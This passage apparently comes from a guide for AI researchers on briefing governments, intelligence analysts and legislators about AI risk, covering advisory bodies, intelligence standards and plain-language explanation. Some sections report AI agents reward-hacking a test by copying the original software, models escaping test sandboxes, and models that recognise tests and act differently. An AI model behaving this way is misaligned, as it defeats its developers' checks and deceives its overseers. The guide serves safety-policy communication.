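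A chief scientific adviser can question the evidence in a submission before the minister reads it. Most British departments have one, often a senior academic who keeps a university post. The adviser may be an engineer or an epidemiologist who knows little about AI, and will want a specialist to call. Expert groups also need outside help. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, starts work on request or on its own initiative, and its secretariat then defines the question before anyone gathers evidence, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. A researcher who offers evidence after drafting has begun may be too late.

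Governments also pay for research they can't do themselves. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the European Commission had hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs that a model is evading human oversight. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Britain's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project in February 2026, when the project's total funding reached £27 million. Researchers who receive this kind of grant stay at a university, but the funder decides which problems get money.

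Secondments and fellowships let researchers work inside government. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more, and the employee can keep their original job. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists in agencies for a year at a time. Outside donors pay for some fellowships.

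Meetings with ministers are the hardest to get. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, counted 314 AI-related meetings held by ministers at Britain's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Most were with industry, and none were with ControlAI. A minister who likes an idea will usually ask civil servants what they think of it. Civil servants who have never heard of the idea will look for problems first, so it helps to brief them before the meeting.

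### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

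Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they wrote the latest edition. A team of more than 30 drafted the chapters, and outside specialists commented on early versions. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by governments and international organizations. The UK government published rules for this process in a notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). A secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, and the writers decide which comments to accept. If a disagreement persists, the report can record the dissenting view.

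The nominees gave "technical feedback only," so no government could veto a sentence. Governments have much more control over the UN's climate panel, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording of an annual report by a two-thirds vote. A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to disown later, but writers who need that approval may drop anything contentious. Bengio's team has kept its independence, and it recommends no policies. It lists 29 countries that nominated someone to its panel, and the United States is not one of them.

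The report is useful to someone writing to a department because finance officials and lawyers can't dismiss it as advocacy as easily as they could a campaign group's paper. Their own country may also have helped produce it. Australian officials, for example, can put questions to Liming Zhu of the national science agency, CSIRO, who represented Australia on the panel, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

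It also goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Alliancy reported that a separate UN scientific panel estimates that the length of software tasks agents can do doubles every four to seven months. If that pace has held, the February figure was too low by a factor of between two and a half and five by late November. A narrower report can appear faster. In September the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, gave the General Assembly a report on AI agents that dealt with the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

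The next summit in the Bletchley series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. Their civil servants will probably write the briefing papers in the spring, so new evidence would be most useful to them then.

### The EU's scientific panel

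The AI Act gave the EU a panel of up to 60 independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises companies such as OpenAI. Unlike Bengio's writers, they have formal powers, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out in detail.

The strongest is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level. With all 60 seats filled, issuing one takes 31 votes. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It may demand documents, test the model or require the company to reduce the risk, or it may close the alert without acting.

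The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. One member, the rapporteur, makes the request with the backing of at least a third of the panel and must show that the task can't be done without the information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see what the company sends, so most of the people who vote on an alert may never see the confidential evidence for it.

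Members can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. They publish their interests and sign a confidentiality declaration. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. This gives them less financial incentive to raise the alarm, which is part of the body's job.

The panel took a long time to set up. Applications closed in September 2025 and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers began two months later. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has since supplied questions for the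 AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke containment and what the companies changed afterwards. It mentions no qualified alert. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first tasks.

Researchers who aren't members can still contribute. If three members ask for a hearing with outsiders, the chair can have one organized, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. Qualified applicants who weren't appointed go on a reserve list for the rest of the two-year term.

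### Hiring by the AI Security Institute

Britain has gone further and hired researchers as officials. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies safeguards, has more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its other senior researchers include people from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

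The AI Security Institute was still recruiting in the autumn of 2026. Its *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers with a deadline of 30 September, promises "direct lines to No. 10." Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a post in model transparency, offers access to reasoning traces from several companies. These are the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, and few outsiders can see them. Candidates typically take technical tests and then talk to a range of staff, their team lead and senior managers.

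The institute's access to models can change, so it may not always match what the job advertisements describe. In October 2026, thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #190* noted in a single line that the institute had regained access, which implies that it had lost some. A researcher who joins to work with the models should ask what happens if a company withdraws them.

These bodies also recruit from a small circle. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel, and sits on both the EU panel and the institute's advisory board. Ten of the EU panel's members, including Bengio and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 report. This overlap helps officials in different capitals work from the same facts, but a minister who hears the same warning from several bodies may be hearing it from many of the same people.

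### Einstein's letter and Bohr's half hour

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He first wanted to warn Belgium, which controlled rich uranium mines in the Congo, so he went to Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family. An acquaintance then introduced Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for President Roosevelt. Sachs thought the warning should go to the president and offered to deliver it himself.

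Einstein signed the letter, dated 2 August. It suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, keep departments informed, watch over the supply of uranium and help find money for experiments. It didn't ask for a program to build a bomb. War broke out in September, and Sachs didn't see Roosevelt until 11 October. Sachs read out a summary he had written, because he doubted that a busy president would study the papers. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt saw that the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing up the country, called in an aide and told him, "This requires action."

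A government committee on uranium met ten days later and agreed to spend $6,000 on materials, but then the work slowed. The large American effort followed a 1941 British study that concluded a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt backed the effort that October, two years after Sachs's visit.

Besides providing an introduction, Sachs knew how Roosevelt took in information and rewrote the case to suit him. The president could grant the request that day at almost no cost, and the war had made a German weapon easy to imagine. But because the request was modest, it led only to a small committee, which moved slowly despite Einstein's fame and Roosevelt's interest.

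The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the British and American bomb project. He wanted the two governments to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, in the hope of agreeing on international control and avoiding an arms race. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt. In London, Bohr had the support of John Anderson, the minister in charge of British atomic work, and of Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society.

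Churchill received Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Churchill spent much of the half hour arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr, a quiet and roundabout speaker, failed to get his point across. When Bohr asked at the end whether he might write, Churchill said he would be honored but hoped the letter wouldn't be about politics. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing in August. But in September the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to make inquiries about Bohr to be sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

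Churchill had already rejected the idea when Anderson put it to him, so a clearer speaker than Bohr would probably have failed too. The timing was also terrible. Bohr was asking Churchill to trust Stalin with a secret he valued highly, and there was no smaller first step Churchill could agree to. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so the secrecy protected less than Churchill believed, though that doesn't prove Bohr's plan would have prevented the arms race.

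Two meetings between such different people can't establish a rule, but they suggest that having a good intermediary matters less than whether the leader already wants what the visitor wants. A researcher who asks a minister for a small testing team is in roughly the same position as Sachs. A researcher who asks a government to halt an AI program it considers vital is closer to Bohr's position, and should expect to need allies in the cabinet, a modest first step, and more than one meeting.

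### Joining or staying outside

Szilard tried to influence government policy on the atomic bomb from both outside and inside government. In 1939 he was free to approach anyone he liked. By July 1945 he was working on the bomb project, knew far more about it, and collected about 70 signatures on a petition urging President Truman to restrain the bomb's use. Because the subject was secret, he had to send the petition through official channels, and it seems never to have reached Truman. Secrecy also prevented Bohr from taking his case to the public after Churchill turned him down. He published an open letter to the United Nations in 1950, after the arms race had begun.

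Few AI researchers in government work under wartime secrecy, but they too accept restrictions in exchange for access. Staff at the AI Security Institute work with the security services and can see model behavior that companies don't publish. They also learn when a decision is due and can help draft the advice on it, while an outsider may first see the policy in a consultation. But British civil servants must serve whichever government is in office, and they need permission to speak or publish about their work, so they can't go to a newspaper if a minister ignores their evidence.

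Outsiders can publish what they like and criticize a minister by name, but they often have to guess at what the department knows, and they may not be invited back if their public criticism is harsh. Members of the EU panel are somewhere in between. They keep their university or nonprofit jobs and can still talk about AI in public, but they can't reveal confidential information they received through the panel.

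Researchers whose main skill is testing models have the most to gain from joining, because that work depends on access. Those who mainly want to argue that the government's policy is wrong should stay outside. A secondment suits people who want to learn how a department makes decisions and then return to research, though their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. Before accepting any of these posts, a researcher should ask to see the publication rules and find out who can block a paper and for how long.

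## Informing intelligence analysts and security agencies

Intelligence analysts usually start from a question that a decision-maker has asked or soon will, such as whether a rival state could build a frontier model without American chips. Other officials collect most of the material, from satellites, intercepted messages, informants and published sources. The analyst decides how far to trust each item, works out what the material shows as a whole and writes an assessment. Colleagues and other agencies challenge it before a minister or president reads it. Analysts also warn leaders about dangers nobody has asked about. They leave policy to others, because readers would trust an assessment less if its author also wanted a particular treaty or ban.

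Outside researchers can help analysts most with weighing evidence. An analyst can read a company's claim that its new model is safe, but may not know whether the tests behind that claim would have detected a dangerous model.

### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. A CIA analyst concluded that they were parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuges, and pointed out that the dimensions matched a rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists.

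In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorize war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most agencies supported the CIA's view that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and the classified text recorded who dissented and why. The public version said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were probably meant for conventional weapons, without disclosing that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. A month earlier, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs." After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq hadn't restarted its nuclear weapons program and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

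The dissent was less clear-cut at the time than it looks now. The Energy Department agreed with the majority, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, so officials could see its objection to the tubes as a technical detail. The Army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly thought the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets, so an official who wanted to trust the specialists would have had to choose between two groups of them.

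A researcher who disagrees with a majority view should therefore state the objection in a sentence that can be kept intact in a summary. The sentence should include who objects, why they would know, and what follows if they are right. The sentence about the tubes might have read: "The government's centrifuge specialists think these tubes are for rockets, and if so, the main physical evidence for a bomb program is gone."

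### What the standards require

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law creating the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the country's intelligence agencies. The law also made the office responsible for keeping assessments timely, objective and independent of politics, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

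Under Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, and separate the evidence from their own assumptions and conclusions. When a judgment depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain how the judgment would change if it is wrong. They should assess rival explanations and name indicators, observable events that would make them revise a judgment. They should also say whether a judgment differs from their earlier published ones. They shouldn't avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

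The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. Analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases such as "roughly even chance," each tied to a numerical range. One analyst with years of test results and another with a single rumor might both give a foreign lab a roughly even chance of success, but only the first could have much confidence in that estimate. Because readers easily confuse the two, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

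Britain has similar rules. After Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq, the government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, whose office now sets common standards and a shared scale of probability words. But the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees Britain's most important assessments, includes senior officials from policy departments such as the Treasury and the Foreign Office. It also normally presents one agreed view, without recording who dissented. A researcher's objection therefore has to reach a British analyst while the text can still change.

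### From a claim to an assessment

The claim that "AI research may soon be automated" is too vague for an analyst to use. "Soon" could mean next year or the 2040s. "Automated" could mean that AI writes most of the code or that nobody directs the work, and a claim that something "may" happen can never turn out wrong. One possible version that follows the standards is below, though the likelihood it gives is only an illustration.

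> There is a roughly even chance that by the end of 2028 at least one AI company will use AI to run most of its research projects from first idea to final result, with people setting only the goals. Confidence in this judgment is low because the companies hold most of the evidence. A UN scientific panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report put the length they could do reliably at about half an hour. If both figures hold, agents will reliably do tasks of between 15 and 180 hours by the end of 2028. However, in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust AI companies' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own staff. The judgment also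 assumes that skill at well-defined software tasks carries over to research. If it doesn't, the estimated likelihood is too high. One alternative is that AI does the programming but people still run the projects, because choosing questions and interpreting results remain hard. Another is that companies exaggerate, and AI does much less of their research than they claim.

An analyst can check the arithmetic. The 34 months between February 2026 and the end of 2028 allow almost five doublings at seven months each, which turns half an hour into about two working days. At four months each, there would be eight and a half doublings, which turns half an hour into more than four working weeks. Both results may be too low because the half-hour figure quickly became outdated.

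An indicator is useful only if the rival explanations predict different results for it. A company's announcement that AI now does more of its research would fit all three explanations, so it would be of little help to an analyst choosing between them. These four indicators would distinguish them better.

| Indicator | If AI runs the research | If people still run it | If companies exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
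| Outside experts judge AI-run projects on unpublished questions | They accept most of the conclusions | They accept the code but reject the conclusions | The AI often fails without help from company staff |
| Companies advertise research jobs | Far fewer posts, with no drop in output | Fewer programming posts, as many senior ones | No clear change |
| Outsiders measure how much computing power it takes to match an older model | It falls much faster than before | It falls slightly faster | It falls at the old rate |
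| Auditors read the research logs | Projects run for weeks without correction | People step in at each main decision | The logs contradict the published figures |

Anyone can count the job advertisements every month, but they are the weakest of the four indicators because a company that is short of money also hires fewer people. The logs would be conclusive, but few outsiders can see them. The researcher should tell the analyst where to look for each indicator and offer to write again when one changes.

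### Contact with the agencies

Agencies know that they need outsiders. According to an earlier directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, they would "seldom have the requisite depth and breadth of expertise" to answer every question. Directive 205, published as ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (2013), governs open conversations between analysts and outside experts. These experts may be foreigners, and the agency may pay them. Analysts must identify an outsider's insight as such if they use it in a finished assessment. Each agency must have an outreach coordinator, who is a sensible first contact for a researcher who knows no analysts. Meetings abroad or with foreigners require coordination in advance, so a researcher in London or Delhi should expect delays.

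Directive 205 does not cover asking an outsider to collect information, even if the request is only implied. An analyst may ask how many chips a lab would need to train a certain model. But if the analyst adds that the researcher will be visiting such a lab in Shanghai next month and could take a look around, the conversation is no longer outreach, and the researcher should refuse. Foreign authorities could treat the visit as spying, and colleagues abroad would have good reason to stop talking to the researcher.

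Most information flows from the researcher to the analyst, and the researcher may never learn whether any of it was new, useful or already known to be wrong. *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the 2008 version of the directive, argued that there could be no "trusted relationships" without some reciprocity. At the time, the CIA was refusing to give the public even unclassified publications from its Open Source Center.

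Researchers can't correct a misunderstanding in an assessment they never see. Before leaving, they can ask the analyst to restate the main point in their own words. They can also ask a question the analyst can answer without revealing secrets, such as "What evidence would change your mind about this?"

A security clearance gives a researcher access to some of the classified evidence. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the application, and investigators then spend months checking the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past. Even with a clearance, a researcher sees only what a particular task requires.

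The restrictions that come with a security clearance last much longer than most tasks that require one. People with access to the most sensitive material usually have to submit related writing for review for the rest of their lives. While they hold the clearance, they must also report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, which is a burden in a field where co-authors often live in several countries. In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that people who read secret material find it hard to learn from anyone who doesn't, because they keep wondering what that person would say if they knew the secrets too.

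A security clearance makes sense for someone who tests whether AI models can explain how to design nuclear weapons, since the correct answers are classified. Researchers who mainly publish and argue in public usually don't need one.

### Findings too sensitive to publish

Sometimes a researcher discovers something that would help an attacker, such as a way to make a popular model write working instructions for a biological weapon. The researcher should keep as few copies of the finding as possible and leave the details out of ordinary email. A first message can describe the kind of danger, the products affected and who else knows, then ask for a named contact and a secure way to send the details.

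The company that makes the model can often fix the problem fastest, so researchers should usually tell the company first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain take reports of software flaws. A White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for a body that works with industry to confirm flaws and coordinate repairs. For biological dangers, the contact is the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at each FBI field office.

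Some intelligence services collect software flaws to use against other countries, so a researcher who wants a flaw fixed should take it to an agency whose job is defense. The researcher should also agree with the agency on a date after which they may publish the findings without the dangerous details.

A finding doesn't normally become classified when a researcher shares it with the US government, which can generally classify only information it owns or controls. There are exceptions, notably for information about nuclear weapons, and export rules can restrict what a researcher shares with foreign colleagues. A university's lawyers should review the plan before anyone sends the details.

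### Security language and its effects

In 2022 the State Department commissioned a report on AI risk from Gladstone AI, a company with four employees. Gladstone talked to more than 200 people in government and industry and published the report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. *Defense in Depth* warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival and recommended that Congress outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power. It also recommended that the government consider jail terms for people who publish the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The report carried a disclaimer that its views were not the department's.

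Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Time magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power. Supporters of open models objected to the jail terms. The evidence was also weak by the standards of Directive 203. Gladstone reported that staff at AI labs privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at 4 to 20 percent. It admitted these estimates were informal and probably biased, but readers couldn't judge the anonymous sources. The department had asked for an action plan, so the assessment and the recommendations came in one document, which gave anyone who disliked the jail terms an excuse to ignore the warning.

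Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, avoided this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They asked what AGI could do to national security and gave five answers:

- It might produce a decisive new weapon.
- It might shift the balance of economic and military power.
- It might help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction.
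- It might act on its own in ways people can't control.
- The pursuit of it might make war more likely.

Mitre and Predd's paper gives officials a list of problems they can use to test any plan, without predicting when AGI will arrive or arguing for a single policy. A crash program to build the decisive weapon first, for example, might deal with the first problem but frighten rivals into attacking and leave less time to work on control. The list makes the paper more useful to an analyst than Gladstone's, though it gives little help in judging how likely each problem is.

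*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a supplier to AI companies and the US military. They argued that if one state came close to dominating the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They opposed a secret American crash program because they thought every state would expect sabotage and none would gain from a reckless sprint.

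This kind of deterrence requires rivals to be able to bomb a data center and to notice a dangerous project in time. All sides also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. An AI breakthrough could be a few pages of code in a building that looks like any other data center, which would make it harder to spot by satellite than a missile silo. A government that mistook an ordinary product for a dangerous project might start a war.

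All three documents show why people use security language. It connects an unfamiliar danger to work agencies already do, such as watching foreign programs, controlling exports and planning for attacks. It can also attract funding, and officials who would ignore a campaigner may listen to someone from RAND.

A focus on foreign threats can point agencies at the wrong danger. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and orders the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States. But the models that broke out of their tests last summer belonged to American companies. The memorandum also orders research on controlling AI systems, but an analyst told to watch foreign labs is badly placed to warn about domestic ones.

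Security language can also lead officials to treat a shared danger as a race. If officials in Washington and Beijing each hear that the other side must not get superintelligence first, both have a reason to cut back on testing, which makes an accident more likely. The rivalry is real, and a briefing that ignores it will sound naive. A researcher can describe it and add a statement that is equally true in both capitals: "A model that nobody can control would endanger China and the United States, whichever country built it."

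### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

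The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) dates the Force from 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February. Hindustan Times reported that the final report to Trump must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

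At its first meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a separate study of the risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability," which is the closest of the three to loss of control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, will lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice are the two outsiders listed as participants in the Force.

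Clayton's two jobs are in tension. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy, but Clayton, their most senior official, now chairs a group that will recommend a policy. This doesn't show that anyone has distorted an assessment. Analysts who feel pressure can complain within their own agency and then to an independent ombuds at ODNI.

CAISSI, the government's testing center, raises similar worries. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials now report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the new arrangement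 might bring it more money. Until it resumes publishing, officials elsewhere in government will depend more on outside tests.

On 3 December, the Force met the six companies that signed September's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." A reviewer applying Directive 203 should send that sentence back, because it would be true of a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a year away.

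Outside AI researchers have no obvious way to brief Trump's AI Task Force. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The White House's account of the first meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, adds civil liberties advocates and law enforcement. Neither list includes universities or independent researchers.

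The science advisers' study is probably the best opportunity. Federal law generally lets the public send written statements to such advisory committees, and a two-page statement on model control, with indicators, would suit the subject. Someone who studies AI incidents could instead send Michael a draft reporting form, which would help him more than an essay. His committee is designing the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches and hacks. Evidence of crimes committed with AI could go to the Justice Department's new task force, the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

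Kupor may also be worth approaching because NSPM-11 gave his office 120 days from June to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. A researcher can ask whether the reserve is accepting names and whether members will need a clearance.

Researchers can also publish their proposals. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, set out priorities for the Force within days of its creation, including the security of open models and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Proposals that work under existing law have the best chance of being adopted, since Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the Force was concentrating on existing legal powers.

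The Force may not outlast its 120 days. Representative Lori Trahan, who is planning a bill on independent testing, has complained that it lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Researchers who send evidence to the Force should also send it to Trahan's office and to the committees that will oversee AI from January.

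## Explaining a technical risk to someone without the background

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Few members of the committees that will oversee AI have technical training either. If a researcher tells them that "the agents reward-hacked the eval and escaped the sandbox," most of them won't try to work out the four or five unfamiliar ideas in that sentence.

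Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, uses the term "inferential distance" for the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to show. In a passage that García Martínez quotes, Yudkowsky writes that people who explain badly usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Specialists stop noticing the steps because they mostly talk to each other.

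### Finding the starting point

The researcher can begin with a question, such as "What do you picture when a company says it has tested a model?" An official who answers "someone types in questions and checks the answers" knows about chatbots, but may not know that models now act on computers by themselves. For that official, the explanation could run like this:

1. Companies now give a model a task and a computer, and the model runs programs until it finishes or gives up.
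2. They train it by scoring the results, so it gets better at whatever raises the score.
3. Sometimes the easiest way to a high score is one that nobody intended, such as finding the answer sheet.
4. Companies run risky tests on computers that they have cut off from the internet.
5. If the answer sheet might be on the internet, a model that is good at breaking into computers may try to get out.

A minister who remembers hospitals leaving patients in ambulances to meet a waiting-time target will understand the third step at once, while another official may need two examples. If the official can't put a step into their own words, the researcher should go back to the last step they could explain.

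None of the five steps uses a technical term. Some common terms and possible replacements are below.

| Term | What to say instead |
|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that does things on a computer as well as answering questions |
| Sandbox | A closed-off computer for running programs that might do damage |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend |
| Chain of thought | The notes a model writes as it works through a problem |
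| Zero-day | A software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about |
| Misaligned | Acting against its developers' intentions |
| Jailbreak | A way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules |

An official who will come across the term "sandbox" in a bill needs to learn it too, but after hearing a plain description. That description also has to match the actual system. Calling a sandbox "a computer with no connection to anything" would be wrong if it could still fetch software from a company server, as the ones in OpenAI's July tests could. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that plain language makes an inaccurate account easier to read but no more accurate.

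Officials also have to repeat what they hear. García Martínez found that parliamentarians hesitate to speak about an argument they can't explain to constituents, even if it convinced them in the meeting. She therefore prefers a few memorable points to a detailed case.

### Expert authority

When García Martínez told parliamentarians that AI could cause human extinction, she expected them to ask "How so?" As a campaign group's policy adviser, she knew she would struggle to convince them alone. She therefore quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which says that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories. Some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Going through the list took two minutes and gave busy parliamentarians a reason to keep listening.

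But a list of names doesn't show why the signatories are worried. It also leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with two of the most prominent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long rejected such warnings. An official who then meets him will have heard from eminent people on both sides and will have no way to choose between them.

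Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that independent scientists share the concern, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that they believe what they say, though they could still be mistaken.

Briefings also tend to overstate the expert support they cite. The first page of Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a four-page handout for Congress, correctly attributes an estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The last page attributes the same estimate to "the CEOs building these systems." A staffer who copies the second version into a speech could embarrass their boss by having them repeat the error.

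### Mechanism

"AI is grown, not built" is one of García Martínez's most useful phrases. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace a fault to a particular line. To make an AI model, they feed huge amounts of data through a network of numbers, and a program adjusts the numbers until the results improve. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it, and looking at the numbers reveals little about how it works. Amodei has guessed that researchers understand perhaps 3 percent of how these models work.

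This explains why companies don't just fix the faulty part, without relying on anyone's reputation. But "grown" makes companies sound more helpless than they are, because they choose the data, decide what to reward and can retrain a model that behaves badly. The line also doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since doctors used general anesthetics safely for generations without knowing quite how they worked.

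The phrase "grown, not built" leaves out what training rewards. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives a good example. During training, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely in future. A briefer could instead say "Engineers reward the result, and the model learns whatever gets it", which is almost as short and explains more.

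### Analogy

Campaigners often ask why AI should be treated differently from bridges, medicines and aircraft. García Martínez sets out the argument that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, which have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. Officials already know how these sectors work, and the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants an exemption for AI. But AI differs from each of these sectors in some way that weakens the comparison.

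| Comparison | What fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Engineers have to prove that a bridge can carry several times its expected load | They can calculate the load. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate what would make a model misbehave |
| Medicines | Regulators approve a drug on trial results, even if nobody fully understands how it works | A drug can't recognize a trial and act differently, while some models do recognize tests. A drug also has far fewer uses |
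| Aircraft | Authorities certify each design and investigate crashes | The rules come from decades of flights and accidents. AI companies replace their models within months |

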